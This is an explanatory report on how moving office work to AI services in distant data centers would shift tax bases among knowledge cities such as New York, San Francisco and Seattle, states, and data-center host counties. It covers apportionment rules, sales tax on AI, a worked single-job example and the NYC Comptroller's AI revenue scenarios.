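# How moving knowledge work into data centers would shift regional tax bases

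## Which governments tax office work, and what each tax attaches to

Moving knowledge work into data centers means that an AI model on remote servers does a task that a paid person used to do in an office, such as reviewing a contract, closing a month's accounts or writing code. Instead of paying a salary for that task, the employer pays an AI provider, which sells access to the model. The provider needs compute (the chips, servers and electricity that run the model) and may own the data center that holds it or rent capacity in someone else's.

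American governments at every level tax office work, mainly by taxing the wage, the employer's profit or sales, the office building, and whatever the worker buys nearby. A government's tax base is the total wages, profit, property or spending it can tax, and one well-paid office job adds to the tax bases of several governments. New York, San Francisco and Seattle are knowledge cities, meaning that their public revenue depends heavily on such jobs. Most of the jobs are in the office-using industries, which are finance, insurance, real estate, information, and professional and business services. The host county, where the data center stands, may be hundreds of miles away and may tax quite different things.

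### Replacing workers and assisting them

A lawyer who drafts faster with a model's help and keeps the job still earns a salary, occupies a desk and buys lunch. Some of the computing happens in a distant data center, but the lawyer still earns the wage in the same place, and it may rise. The city has a fiscal problem when the firm lets the lawyer go or never hires the next one. Both count as replacement. The missing hire is harder to detect because there is no layoff and slow hiring has many possible causes.

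In *Comments on New York City's Executive Budget For Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected chief financial officer, modeled five paths for AI through 2030. The office estimated how fast the city's economically sensitive taxes (on personal income, business income, sales and real estate deals) would grow on each. In the baseline, they grow 3.1 percent a year. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, they grow 4.2 percent a year, and the city collects $8.0 billion more than the baseline over four fiscal years. If AI displaces more workers than it helps, they grow 1.9 percent a year, and the city collects $5.5 billion less. In a severe version, which the office gives a 5 percent chance, the city loses about 7,900 office-using jobs a year and $14.4 billion in revenue.

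The city collects less in the moderate replacement case than in the baseline, even though Wall Street profits are higher, at $54.6 billion a year against $51.8 billion. A collapse of the AI boom costs the city $8.8 billion by 2030, more than moderate job replacement does, although revenue nearly recovers by the end of the period. These figures come from a model, with probabilities assigned by judgment, and they exclude the property tax.

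The AI boom matters to city budgets partly because AI companies' engineers, salespeople and managers mostly work in cities, far from the servers. The New York City Comptroller attributes some of Manhattan's brisk office leasing in 2026 to large AI firms. The industry can therefore enlarge the tax base of a city that relies on knowledge work through its staff, while its products shrink that base elsewhere in the city. A city without AI offices would lose tax base without gaining any from AI staff.

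### Taxes on wages

The federal government collects income tax on an office salary, as well as payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare. Employer and employee each pay 6.2 percent for Social Security, on wages up to $184,500 in 2026, and 1.45 percent for Medicare on all wages. High earners pay a further 0.9 percent for Medicare. These taxes do not depend on where in the country the employee lives or works. If the wage disappears, the national programs lose this revenue, which does not directly affect city budgets.

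A state with an income tax generally taxes its residents on all their earnings, wherever they earn them, and taxes nonresidents on what they earn by working inside its borders. Someone who lives in New Jersey and works in Manhattan owes New York State tax on the salary, and New Jersey gives a credit so that the same wage is not taxed in full twice. The rules that decide which government may tax a given wage, profit or sale are called sourcing rules, and they vary. Some neighboring states agree to tax commuters only in the state where they live, while New York generally also taxes what a commuter earns on days worked from home in New Jersey, if the employee works there for personal convenience.

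New York City's personal income tax depends only on residence, so a Queens resident who commutes to Connecticut pays it in full and a Connecticut resident who commutes to Wall Street owes none. The city taxed commuters' wages at 0.45 percent until the state legislature repealed that tax in 1999, and the city cannot restore it without the legislature's approval. It still collects revenue from commuters indirectly, through sales tax on their purchases, business tax on their employers and property tax on the buildings where they work. Employers in and around the city also pay a payroll tax, but that money goes to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the subways, not to the city.

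Even among residents, office wages are only part of the base. The comptroller forecasts that employers will withhold about $15.1 billion from paychecks in fiscal 2027, roughly 73 percent of the income tax total. That total includes the pass-through entity tax, which partnerships and similar firms can elect to pay on their owners' behalf. Most of the rest comes from business profits and investment gains, which may stay steady or grow when a firm cuts its staff.

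Philadelphia and Columbus, Ohio, each levy a local wage tax on both residents and commuters. Philadelphia's rate is between 3 and 4 percent, slightly lower for commuters. Columbus charges 2.5 percent, with a credit for residents who pay another city's tax on the same earnings. When a suburban accountant loses a downtown job, Philadelphia therefore loses wage tax revenue. New York City would lose no income tax in the same situation, because it does not tax commuters' income.

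Seattle has no personal income tax, but it has a payroll expense tax called JumpStart, which the local news site PubliCola describes as a 2020 tax on high-end salaries. Unlike the federal payroll taxes, it applies only to large employers and their highly paid staff, the employer alone pays it, and the money goes to the city. As the council first enacted it, companies with more than $7 million in Seattle payroll paid between 0.7 and 2.4 percent on pay of $150,000 and above. Where the employee lives matters little if the job is in Seattle.

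Since stock makes up much of the pay at technology companies, revenue from the tax rises and falls with share prices. The City of Seattle attributed the tax's expected 6.4 percent growth in 2025 to a record stock market. A job that moves a few miles across Lake Washington to Bellevue leaves the tax base. Seattle lost 1.3 percent of its jobs between 2023 and 2025 while Bellevue gained 12.6 percent, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *New taxes on the table as Mayor Wilson looks to balance*, though these figures do not establish that the tax drove the jobs out.

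### Taxes on employers, buildings and spending

New York City taxes business profit. A company that operates in many places uses a formula to divide its taxable profit among them (apportionment). San Francisco and Seattle mainly tax gross receipts, meaning sales before deducting costs, so a firm can owe tax in a year when it loses money.

San Francisco taxes a company's sales in the city plus a share of its worldwide sales, and that share generally equals the portion of its payroll that is in San Francisco (San Francisco Controller's Office, *FY 2026-27 and FY 2027-28 Revenue Letter*, 2026). A company that cuts its San Francisco staff faster than its staff elsewhere therefore lowers its tax bill even if it sells as much as before. Growth in worldwide sales raises tax bills, and at present this effect is larger. Among companies that had filed their 2025 returns, worldwide sales rose more than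 30 percent and sales in the city a little over 10 percent, and the city's business tax revenue rose with them.

Seattle's business and occupation tax has a simpler base, a firm's receipts. In November 2025, voters exempted firms with less than $2 million in receipts and raised the rates for everyone else by 54%. The City of Seattle's *General Fund Revenue Overview* puts the 2026 yield at $479 million, up from $385 million in 2025.

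The commercial property tax attaches to a building. The owner pays it, wherever the tenants' employees live, and recovers some or all of it through rent. It therefore raises some revenue from commuters whom an income tax misses. Local assessors set the taxable value, which usually lags the market, so revenue responds slowly when tenants leave. Cities' dependence on the tax varies a good deal. Auxier and Brosy, in *Navigating The Looming Commercial Property Tax Shortfall*, compared 47 large cities and found that it supplied 20 percent or more of general revenue in Boston, Knoxville, Manchester and Dallas.

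Cities may also tax the sale of a building. Revenue from this transfer tax varies widely from year to year because it depends on how many towers are sold. San Francisco collected $177.7 million from it in fiscal 2023–24 and budgeted $358.8 million for 2026–27.

Sales tax generally attaches to the place where the customer buys or receives something. Office workers pay it at lunch counters and shops, and their employers pay it on furniture and computers. The San Francisco controller links the slow recovery of the city's sales tax to office vacancy above 30 percent and lower attendance in leased offices. State law determines which sales are taxable, and it can change quickly. Washington's legislature recently extended the tax to more services, which is one reason Seattle expects 16.7 percent more sales tax revenue in 2026.

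### How much each city depends on each tax

The table gives each tax as a share of local tax revenue. The New York figures combine data from the comptroller's two 2026 budget reports. The San Francisco figures come from the mayor's proposed general fund, which pays for most ordinary services, and the Seattle figures come from that city's adopted general fund. Shares may not add to 100 because of rounding.

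| Share of local tax revenue | New York City, fiscal 2027 | San Francisco, fiscal 2026–27 | Seattle, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax (homes and businesses) | 42% | 47% | 23% |
| Personal income tax | 23% | none | none |
| Payroll expense tax | none | none | 12% |
| Business taxes | 13% (mainly profit) | 31% (mainly gross receipts) | 27% (gross receipts) |
| Sales tax | 13% | 4% | 23% |
| Tax on real estate sales | 3% | 7% | outside the general fund |
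| Other taxes | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| Total local taxes | $88.7 billion | $5.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

The West Coast columns understate how much those cities rely on employers. San Francisco collects a further gross receipts tax for homelessness programs, which it expects to bring in $465 million in 2026–27 outside the general fund. Seattle keeps its payroll tax, JumpStart, in a separate fund, and the table counts only the $211 million that the city planned to transfer out of it. *Council Debates Seattle's Future Budget Sustainability* (Sundberg, 2026) describes a council package for 2027 that spends down JumpStart reserves on one-time items.

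These taxes pay for services that people notice. Education takes just over a quarter of New York City's $125.8 billion budget. In Seattle, the mayor's 2026 proposal would put more than half of the general fund toward public safety (Capitol Hill Seattle, 2025).

A city that loses revenue from one tax cannot always make it up by raising another. New York City controls only its property tax, and the state legislature must approve changes to the rest (*Mamdani's First Budget*, Phenomenal World, 2025). The state constitution also limits the property tax the city may levy for operating expenses to 2.5 percent of the average full value of its taxable real estate over five years. In February 2026 the mayor proposed, and later dropped, a 9.5 percent property tax increase worth $3.7 billion. The comptroller said it would have used nearly all the room left under that limit. The Fiscal Policy Institute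 (2026), a research group, wants the state to let the city raise $5.5 billion from its own personal income and corporate taxes. Those taxes are also the most at risk if AI takes over the jobs of well-paid residents.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers and no local tax on wages. It relies on property taxes, which apply to business equipment as well as buildings, so servers are part of its tax base. Some office work may move from Manhattan to data centers in Loudoun, where the taxes are very different.

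## What happens to the taxes on one job when a distant data center does the work

In this example, an unmarried New York City resident earns $150,000 a year in a Manhattan office. The employer replaces this worker with an AI provider's services, which cost $20,000 a year and run on servers in a Virginia county. The tax rates are real, but the worker, the price and several other inputs are assumptions. The example also assumes that the worker finds no other job and that the desk stays empty. If the worker soon earned a similar salary elsewhere in the city, the city would lose very little.

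The employer saves $130,000 a year. It saves payroll tax, benefits and rent as well, which the illustration leaves out of that figure.

### What the city and state lose

Under the 2026 schedules of the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, a single filer with $150,000 of income takes an $8,000 standard deduction, which leaves $142,000 of taxable income. New York City charges $1,813 plus 3.876 percent of everything above $50,000, for a total of $5,379. The state charges $8,291, partly because it gradually withdraws the benefit of its lower brackets from people with incomes above $107,650. A school tax credit returns about $380 to the worker out of the state's share.

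The estimates of the other losses are rougher. The worker takes home about $100,000 after federal taxes. Suppose $30,000 of that is spent on taxable purchases in the city, which exclude rent and groceries. The city's sales tax rate is 4.5 percent and the state's is 4 percent. Suppose also that the worker's share of the office is 150 square feet and the owner pays $20 of property tax per square foot. The city loses that property tax only once the assessor lowers the building's value.

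| Tax lost each year | City | State |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on the salary | $5,379 | $8,291 |
| Sales tax on the worker's spending | $1,350 | $1,200 |
| Property tax on the office space | $3,000 | none |
| Total | $9,729 | $9,491 |

How much of the lost tax revenue the city and state recover depends on how they tax company profits and whether they tax sales of AI services.

### How states divide a company's profit

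Apportionment starts from a company's national profit. Each state that has the right to tax the company then applies its own rate to a fraction of that profit.

A company can owe tax in New York without having an office there. The state taxes any business with more than $1 million of receipts from New York, according to the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group. New York City's threshold is $1,128,000, according to its Department of Finance. An AI provider with engineers in San Francisco and servers in Virginia owes the city business tax once its receipts from New York City customers reach that threshold.

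The traditional formula averages the shares of a company's property, payroll and sales that are in the state. Most states now count only sales, a method called single-sales-factor apportionment. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy research group, explains that states adopted it to "export" the tax. It lowers the tax on companies with many buildings and employees in the state but few customers there, and raises it on distant companies that sell a lot into the state.

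Servers count as property, so the formula for apportioning profit among states matters a great deal to a host state. For example, an AI provider with $100 million of profit might have half of its property, 10 percent of its payroll and 3 percent of its customers in one state with a 6 percent tax.

- With three equal factors, the state taxes 21 percent of the profit and collects $1.26 million.
- If sales count twice, it taxes 16.5 percent and collects $990,000.
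- If only sales count, it taxes 3 percent and collects $180,000, exactly what it would collect if the servers stood somewhere else.

States must also decide where a sale of services takes place. Most use the customer's location (market-based sourcing). A few use the place where the seller does the work, usually measured by where it incurs its costs, and under that rule a data center can bring a good deal of taxable profit to its state.

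Virginia is the main exception among the states that matter here. Its general formula uses property, payroll and sales (Virginia Administrative Code's *What income apportioned and how*), it counts sales twice, and its rate is 6 percent (Area Development's *Virginia Basic Business Taxes*). Virginia also counts a whole sale of services as its own if the seller incurs more of the cost there than in any other state. Virginia Administrative Code's *When certain other sales deemed in this Commonwealth* gives the example of a company that runs a data processing center in Virginia for customers across the eastern United States, all of whose sales count as Virginia sales. If the imaginary provider above met that test, its sales factor would be 100 percent instead of 3 percent, and Virginia would tax 65 percent of its profit.

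*Virginia's Most Significant Tax Developments*, from the Virginia Society of CPAs, reports the case of a company that made over 95 percent of its sales outside Virginia. Virginia still claimed nearly all of its receipts for tax purposes, because the company's employees developed the service there and its servers were there too. Other states taxed the same sales based on where the customers were, so the company paid tax on more than 120 percent of its income.

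An AI provider that rents its computing power from a data center owner may avoid this rule, because Virginia does not count work that an independent contractor does for the seller. The activity in Virginia would then belong to the owner, and the state could tax only the owner's smaller profit on hosting.

Under the Code of Virginia's *Apportionment; taxpayers with enterprise data center operations*, a company that agrees with the state to invest at least $150 million in a data center, mostly for its own use, divides its profit among states by sales alone. Its servers and Virginia payroll no longer count in the formula. If the company spends more on providing its services in another state than in Virginia, its Virginia sales may also be close to zero. Certain companies that meet investment and job targets can subtract even their Virginia sales for seven years.

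The legislature has considered moving everyone to sourcing by customer location. Bills to do so failed in 2025, and a work group then studied the change (Virginia Department of Taxation's *Department of Taxation Study Regarding Adopting Market-based Sourcing in Virginia* (2025)). Another bill followed in 2026, and the Virginia Department of Taxation's *2026 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) analyzed it in February. If Virginia makes the switch, it will give up most of its claim to tax profits earned with servers in the state.

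More than a decade ago, Texas began assigning internet hosting receipts to the customer's location. The state has no ordinary corporate income tax, but its franchise tax applies to a company's margin, roughly revenue less certain costs, in proportion to the share of its receipts that belong to Texas. For most services, a receipt belongs to Texas if the seller's staff or property do the work there (KPMG's *Texas* (2023)). Supporters of changing this rule for hosting complained that a company with servers in Texas could pay many times more than an out-of-state rival with the same Texas sales (Texas House Ways & Means Committee's *Texas House Bill HB416 House Committee Report / Analysis* (2013)). They expected the change to attract data centers and increase sales and property tax revenue. A hosting receipt now counts as Texas business only if the customer is in Texas (Texas Tax Code's *Tex.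 Tax Code Section 171.106*). The definition of hosting covers data processing and on-demand access to computer services (KPMG (2021)), so it probably includes access to an AI model.

New York and California both tax a share of a company's income based on sales alone, and they count sales where the customer is. California allows exceptions, and a court there recently let a company use three factors after finding that sales alone overstated its activity in the state (Arvold and Myers 2026, *Quarterly State Income Tax Roundup*). Ohio has no corporate income tax and instead charges larger businesses 0.26 percent of their gross receipts from Ohio customers.

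### Whether the AI bill is a taxable sale

In January 2026 no state had a sales tax specifically on AI, according to Eisenstein and Caissie's *What's New in the World of AI and State Tax?* (2026). States tax an AI service if it fits a category they already tax, such as software, data processing or information. Many decide this by asking what the customer is really buying, which tax lawyers call the true object of the sale. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot may be buying the use of software or answers that the provider produces on its own machines. Eisenstein and Caissie lean toward the second view, since customers could not generate the answers on their own equipment.

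Only Indiana and Illinois had ruled on generative chatbots by then. Indiana decided that a chatbot is a nontaxable service. Illinois decided that it is software used over the internet, which Illinois does not tax. Neither ruling settles whether chatbots are taxable in the 21 or so states that tax such software.

New York is one of them. In its guidance *Computer Software* (2014), the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance treats the sale as taking place where the customer's staff use the software, not where the code is. An employer with users in several states owes New York tax only on the New York portion. New York City therefore collects the same tax on the sale whether the servers are in Brooklyn or Virginia.

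New York is less certain to tax an AI service as software when the service does a whole job, because the state does not tax consulting or programming. Alston & Bird's *New York Court Determines That Taxpayer's Temporary Labor Services Are Taxable* (2026) describes a recent decision that favors the tax department. Beeline.com, which helps businesses hire and manage temporary workers through an online system, argued that it sold a service. The court upheld the tax because it found that clients were mainly paying for the system, and it gave more weight to the company's contracts and website than to its testimony. The case did not involve AI, but an AI provider whose contracts sell access to a model would face a similar argument.

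The illustration therefore assumes that New York charges sales tax on the AI bill. The city collects $900 on $20,000 and the state collects $800. Salaries are not subject to sales tax, so this revenue is new, but it replaces income tax on a salary more than seven times as large as the bill.

Texas and Ohio also tax software that customers use remotely. Texas classes it as data processing and taxes only part of the charge. Its rule excludes work that depends on the provider's knowledge and judgment, and Eisenstein and Caissie think AI providers could argue that this exclusion covers a model's expertise. Washington taxes a broad class of automated digital services, so Seattle can probably collect sales tax on AI. San Francisco could not do so at the start of 2026 because California did not tax remotely used software. A California revenue bill has since included an expansion of the sales tax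 to digital products, the accounting firm Plante Moran (2026) reported in July.

Sellers' practices are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Understanding your billing address and tax calculation* says a customer's billing address determines the tax. *Sales tax collection for US customers* (2026), from the AI code review company CodeRabbit, lists New York, Texas and Ohio as states where the company collects sales tax, but not California or Virginia. The list is weak evidence about the law, because companies often do not have to collect tax in states where they sell little.

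| State | Where a data center company's service profit belongs | Does sales tax cover AI services? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Where customers are | Probably, as software |
| California | Where customers are, with exceptions | Not at the start of 2026; law changing |
| Virginia | Where the seller does most of the work; property and payroll also count, except for large investors in their own data centers | No |
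| Texas | Where customers are, for hosting | Probably, as data processing, on part of the price |
| Ohio | No profit tax; a small tax on receipts from Ohio customers | Probably, for business customers |

### Who ends up with the $130,000

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, describe how a displaced wage can leave the tax base. The money can become profit, which most rich countries tax more lightly than wages, and that profit can go to companies abroad. The money can also reach consumers as lower prices, which no government taxes as income. They simulated six scenarios for an average rich country over ten years. Tax revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15 percent lower, and was up to 28 percent lower after subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers. They do not present these results as predictions. The outcome varies even more for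 a single city, because it also depends on where the customers and owners live.

If the employer keeps the money, its taxable profit rises by $130,000, and the federal government can take 21 percent of that, or $27,300. New York State taxes the profit of larger corporations at 7.25 percent and the city at 8.85 percent, according to *How LLC Owners Save on Taxes in 2026*, from the tax-advice site Uncle Kam. Each applies its rate only to the share of the company's profit that matches the share of its sales made there. If 10 percent of sales are to customers in the city and 15 percent are to customers statewide, including the city, the city collects $1,151 and the state $1,414.

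If the company had only local customers, the city would collect $11,505 on the extra profit, more than it lost with the job. If the AI bill is also taxed, the city breaks even when about 74 percent of the employer's sales are in the city. Most large banks, media companies and law firms in Manhattan are probably well below that share.

The remaining profit belongs to shareholders. Those who live in the city pay city income tax on dividends and on gains when they sell their shares, but most shareholders of a national company live elsewhere, and pension funds pay nothing. If the employer is instead a partnership, such as a law firm, and all the partners live in the city, they owe up to 3.876 percent on the additional $130,000, or about $5,040, which nearly replaces the associate's income tax.

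An AI provider without serious competitors might capture much of the savings by charging $150,000 for the service. The employer could still accept that price because it would also save on payroll tax, benefits and rent. Sales tax on the AI bill would then rise to $6,750 for the city and $6,000 for the state.

The provider's profit is harder to trace because apportionment applies to the whole company, not to each sale. Suppose the provider has $10 billion in sales, 5 percent of them in the city, and an overall profit margin of 20 percent. Selling this one service for $150,000, at a cost of $16,000, raises its total profit and slightly raises the city's share of its sales. Together these add about $35,200 to the profit that the city can tax, which yields $3,115 in tax.

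The amount the city collects depends heavily on how profitable the provider's other business is. If the provider breaks even on everything else, the city collects only $593. If it charges every customer a similarly large markup, the city can tax the whole $134,000 profit on the sale and collects $11,859. A provider with large deductions for chips and research might have no taxable profit.

**Customers pay less.** Competition among AI providers keeps the price of the service at $20,000, and competition among employers forces them to cut their prices by the full $130,000. No government taxes a price cut. If the customers are households, they can spend their savings on other things, and the city collects sales tax on any taxable goods they buy there. If the 10 percent of customers who are in the city spend 30 percent of their savings that way, the city collects $176. If the customers are businesses,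 their profits may rise, and states divide those profits according to where the businesses' own customers are.

Price cuts reduce tax revenue more in cities that tax gross receipts. A Seattle employer that keeps the saving from moving a job to a data center has the same receipts and pays the same business tax, but if it passes the saving on to customers, its receipts fall and it pays less tax.

### The formulas and the results

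The change in the city's yearly revenue is:

ΔC = −J + s × A + p × F + s × r × L

- J is the tax the city loses with the job, $9,729 here.
- s is the city's sales tax rate, 4.5 percent, or zero where the state does not tax AI services (in the s × A term only).
- A is the yearly bill for AI services.
- p is the city's tax rate on business profit, 8.85 percent.
- F is the extra profit, of the employer and the AI provider together, that apportionment assigns to the city.
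- L is the total amount by which customers' prices fall.
- r is the share of L that customers spend on taxable purchases in the city, 3 percent here.

The host county has a much shorter formula:

ΔH = h × u × K

- K is what the servers that do this work cost when new, assumed to be $20,000.
- u is the average share of that cost that the county taxes over the servers' life, assumed to be 30 percent because the taxable value falls as they age.
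- h is the county's tax rate on equipment, assumed to be 4 percent, which is close to the rates in Northern Virginia.

The county therefore gains $240 a year, and its tax on the building might add another $50. In the table, a $20,000 AI bill is assumed to give the provider a $4,000 profit, all of which the city can tax.

| Yearly change | Employer keeps the saving | AI provider takes it | Customers pay less |
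|---|---|---|---|
| City: taxes lost with the job | −$9,729 | −$9,729 | −$9,729 |
| City: sales tax on the AI bill | +$900 | +$6,750 | +$900 |
| City: tax on extra profit | +$1,505 | +$3,115 | +$354 |
| City: sales tax on customers' spending | none | none | +$176 |
| **City, net** | **−$7,324** | **+$136** | **−$8,299** |
| State of New York, net | −$6,987 | −$713 | −$8,167 |
| Host county | +$240 | +$240 | +$240 |

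The city roughly breaks even if the AI provider charges as much as the worker earned, but only because New York's sales tax applies to AI services. Without that tax, the city would lose $6,614 a year at the same price. High AI prices would also discourage employers from replacing workers, so the city would probably lose the fewest jobs when it recovers the most tax per job.

The county's gain is the same in every column because a higher price does not require more servers.

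Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter. Each row below starts from the case in which the employer keeps the saving.

| Change to the example | City | Host county |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$7,324 | +$240 |
| AI bill is $2,000, with a tenth of the servers | −$8,294 | +$24 |
| AI bill is $100,000, with five times the servers | −$3,016 | +$1,200 |
| All of the employer's customers are in the city | +$3,030 | +$240 |
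| State does not tax AI services | −$8,224 | +$240 |
| County exempts servers | −$7,324 | none |
| County taxes servers at 8 percent | −$7,324 | +$480 |

The city's revenue depends most on who keeps the saving and, if the employer keeps it, where the employer's customers are. The price of compute is the next most important factor. As it falls, the city collects less sales tax on the AI bill and only a little more profit tax from the larger saving. The county's revenue depends most on the amount of compute per job, then on the county's tax rate. In this example, the county would still collect less than $500 if it doubled its rate. An exemption would eliminate the county's gain.

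### How much of the tax base relocates

In the example, machines in Virginia take over the work, but very little of the income moves with it. When a company moves an office from Manhattan to Dallas, the salaries, desks and lunch spending all move too, so Dallas gains part of what Manhattan loses. The $150,000 salary in the example was taxable in New York every year, while the servers that replaced it have an average taxable value of $6,000 in the host county.

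Most of the rest goes to customers or to shareholders of the employer or the AI provider, who may live anywhere. The $20,000 bill pays for electricity, chips, engineers and a few data center technicians, and only some of that spending is in the county. *The Smarter State?* (Agrawal and Fox, 2026) concludes more generally that AI shifts income from labor to capital, and state and local tax bases toward consumption and the places where customers are. Governments generally have a claim on that base because they have many customers in their territory, not because they have many servers.

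More compute per worker would narrow the gap, and AI agents that run all day may need a lot of it. But at the assumed tax rate, a county would need about $810,000 worth of servers per replaced worker to collect the $9,729 that New York City lost.

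## Income and payroll taxes in cities that depend on office wages

If a distant data center takes over a $150,000 job in New York and the worker finds nothing else, the city usually loses several thousand dollars a year. The effect on the whole budget depends on how many such jobs are lost and on what AI does in the same years to Wall Street profits and share prices, which also affect the city's tax revenue. The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (May 2026) combines these effects in five scenarios.

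### From national scenarios to city revenue

The comptroller's office began with four national scenarios that the research firm Moody's Analytics modeled in February 2026. Each gives a path for economic growth, jobs, share prices and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Moody's set the probabilities by averaging its own estimates with one from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Route Fifty's *AI is a 'New York story'* (2026). The comptroller's staff added a fifth, severe scenario called the AI Shockwave. They gave it a 5 percent chance and lowered the baseline's from 40 percent to 35, citing the rapid growth of AI investment and computing since the start of the year. They then ran all five scenarios through their own models of the city's jobs, wages, Wall Street profits and taxes.

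In the AI Falls Flat scenario, investors decide they have overbuilt, share prices drop nearly 35 percent, and a short national recession removes 3.3 million private-sector jobs, which return by the end of 2028. In Job Replacement, AI works better than expected and employers cut 1.4 million jobs. Profits rise at first, until weak wages and spending begin to hurt them. In the Shockwave, the country loses 5.4 million jobs, almost 2 million of them in office-using industries. The labor share falls 1.5 percentage points by 2030, compared with 0.7 in both the baseline and Job Replacement. In the model, Job Replacement therefore differs from the baseline because of slower growth and hiring, with no larger shift from wages to profits.

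The table gives the results for New York City. The job figures are yearly averages for 2026 to 2030, and the last two columns compare tax revenue with the baseline.

| Scenario | Probability | Private-sector jobs added a year | Office jobs added a year | Revenue gap, fiscal 2027–2030 | Revenue gap, fiscal 2030 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy (baseline) | 35% | 52,000 | 21,000 | none | none |
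| AI Falls Flat | 25% | 51,000 | 19,000 | about −$9 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Job Replacement | 20% | 33,000 | 15,000 | −$5.5 billion | −$2.2 billion |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | 58,000 | 21,000 | about +$8 billion | +$2.4 billion |
| AI Shockwave | 5% | 3,000 | −8,000 | about −$14 billion | −$4.5 billion |

The office modeled taxes on income, business, sales and real estate deals, which bring in about $43.6 billion in fiscal 2026, roughly half of the city's tax revenue. It left out the property tax because that tax responds to the economy with a lag, so a long slump in office work would cost the city more than the losses from the modeled taxes alone.

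In the investment bust scenario, Wall Street profits are $33.1 billion in 2026 instead of $51.6 billion, total wages hardly grow in 2027, and revenue drops by $3.4 billion in a single fiscal year before the economy recovers. In the Job Replacement scenario, revenue has no comparable one-year drop but stays near $44 billion for three years. The income tax loses the most, while business taxes hold up because profit margins widen.

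Ending the comparison in 2030 makes Job Replacement look milder than it is. By then the city has nearly recovered from the bust, but under Job Replacement it is still $2.2 billion a year short. If both annual gaps stayed the same after 2030, the total shortfall under Job Replacement would overtake the bust's in about 2032.

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an expected loss of about $2.8 billion over four years, or 1.5 percent of baseline revenue. More than half of the expected downside comes from the bust, so on these estimates AI disappointing its investors is a bigger risk to the city's revenue this decade than AI doing office work well. The office drew up the scenarios before the war in Iran, so they don't account for it.

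In the Shockwave scenario, the private sector loses more than 110,000 jobs in 2027, nearly three in five of them in office-using industries, and Wall Street profits fall for three straight years. Total wages do not grow in 2028. At the end of 2030, the city has 145,000 fewer office jobs than in the baseline, and wage income is about 7 percent lower.

### What a rainy day fund could cover

The comptroller, Mark Levine, wants the city to build its rainy day fund to 16 percent of annual tax revenue, with 10 percent as a floor. The target comes from past downturns, in which revenue fell short of trend by a cumulative 16 percent of a year's revenue before fully recovering. Meeting the target would take a fund of $13.5 billion, close to the cost of the Shockwave. The fund holds about $2.0 billion. A separate trust for retirees' health benefits, which the city has also drawn on in bad years, holds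 $5.2 billion.

In the bust scenario, the two funds together would cover the first two years and run out early in the third, while a full fund of $13.5 billion would more than cover the whole loss. A reserve suits a bust better than it suits the Job Replacement scenario, because revenue recovers after a bust and the city can refill the fund. Under Job Replacement, a full fund would have about $8 billion left after covering the losses through 2030, enough for less than four more years at the 2030 gap. The city would then have to cut spending or raise taxes, though it would have had time to plan.

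Levine also wants automatic deposits when revenue surges and fixed rules for withdrawals that would allow them for AI disruption, among other reasons, Route Fifty reported. To find the money, Levine suggested slowing the growth of a rental voucher program and merging schools with falling enrollment.

The city's wider cushion, which adds prepaid expenses and other reserves to the two funds, has instead shrunk, from $12.43 billion at the start of fiscal 2026 to $8.36 billion at the start of fiscal 2027, according to the New York City Comptroller. In the first half of 2026, Moody's and Fitch put the city on negative outlook over deficits that they traced to spending, according to Breckinridge's *Mid-Year Municipal Market Outlook 2026* (2026). In November the comptroller's annual financial report still showed spending growing faster than revenue, as the local news site BKReader reported in *NYC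 Comptroller Releases FY 2026 Financial Report*. The reserves shrank even as tax collections rose, which is a bad sign for how the city would fare in a slump.

### How Tufts ranks metropolitan areas by risk

New York is unusual in having its own forecast. For other places, the most detailed figures come from the American AI Jobs Risk Index, which covers 784 occupations and 530 metropolitan and other areas. Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University's Fletcher School, released the index in March 2026. The center's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) gives a median estimate of 9.3 million American jobs lost to AI, about 6 percent of those it analyzed.

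Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* distinguishes exposure from vulnerability. Exposure measures how far AI can be applied to the tasks in a job, and combines three earlier academic scores. Vulnerability is a separate estimate of how many jobs will be lost.

They started with data on what people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for, which shows the tasks that users already hand over to a model. They assumed that the most automated tasks are 25 percent automated today and scaled all other tasks to match. Then they moved every task along the same S-shaped curve:

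a′ = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵ × (1 − a) / a)

- a is the share of a task that AI does now.
- a′ is the share that AI does later.
- 5 is the distance along the curve, which the researchers chose.

In the researchers' projection, a task that is 1 percent automated today becomes 60 percent automated, and a task at 10 percent reaches 94 percent. They removed the automated portion of each occupation, then calculated how much work remained and how much expertise it required. They converted the changes in work and expertise into job losses using a formula that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson had fitted to recent decades of employment data. Finally, they reduced the losses for physical jobs and applied the results to each area's mix of occupations.

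The most important step is the movement along the curve, and the researchers chose its length. They say that this length has no fixed conversion into years, yet the published headline places the losses in the next two to five years. The 25 percent starting point is also an assumption, and Digital Planet deliberately excluded any jobs that AI creates. The ranking of places follows mostly from their occupations, so it is more reliable than the number of jobs lost or the date.

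San Jose has the highest share of jobs at risk, 9.9 percent, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh also rank high. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who chairs Digital Planet, told *Fortune* that 14 knowledge-driven areas face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas and more than five times the income loss. The New York area has a lower rate but the most jobs at risk, more than 600,000 of about 9 million.

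That total is far larger than the gap in any of the comptroller's forecasts, which never exceeds 259,000 jobs even in the Shockwave scenario. Digital Planet counts gross losses across the metropolitan area, while the comptroller counts only the city and accounts for people who find other work. A budget office that put 600,000 lost jobs into its revenue model would therefore overstate the lost revenue.

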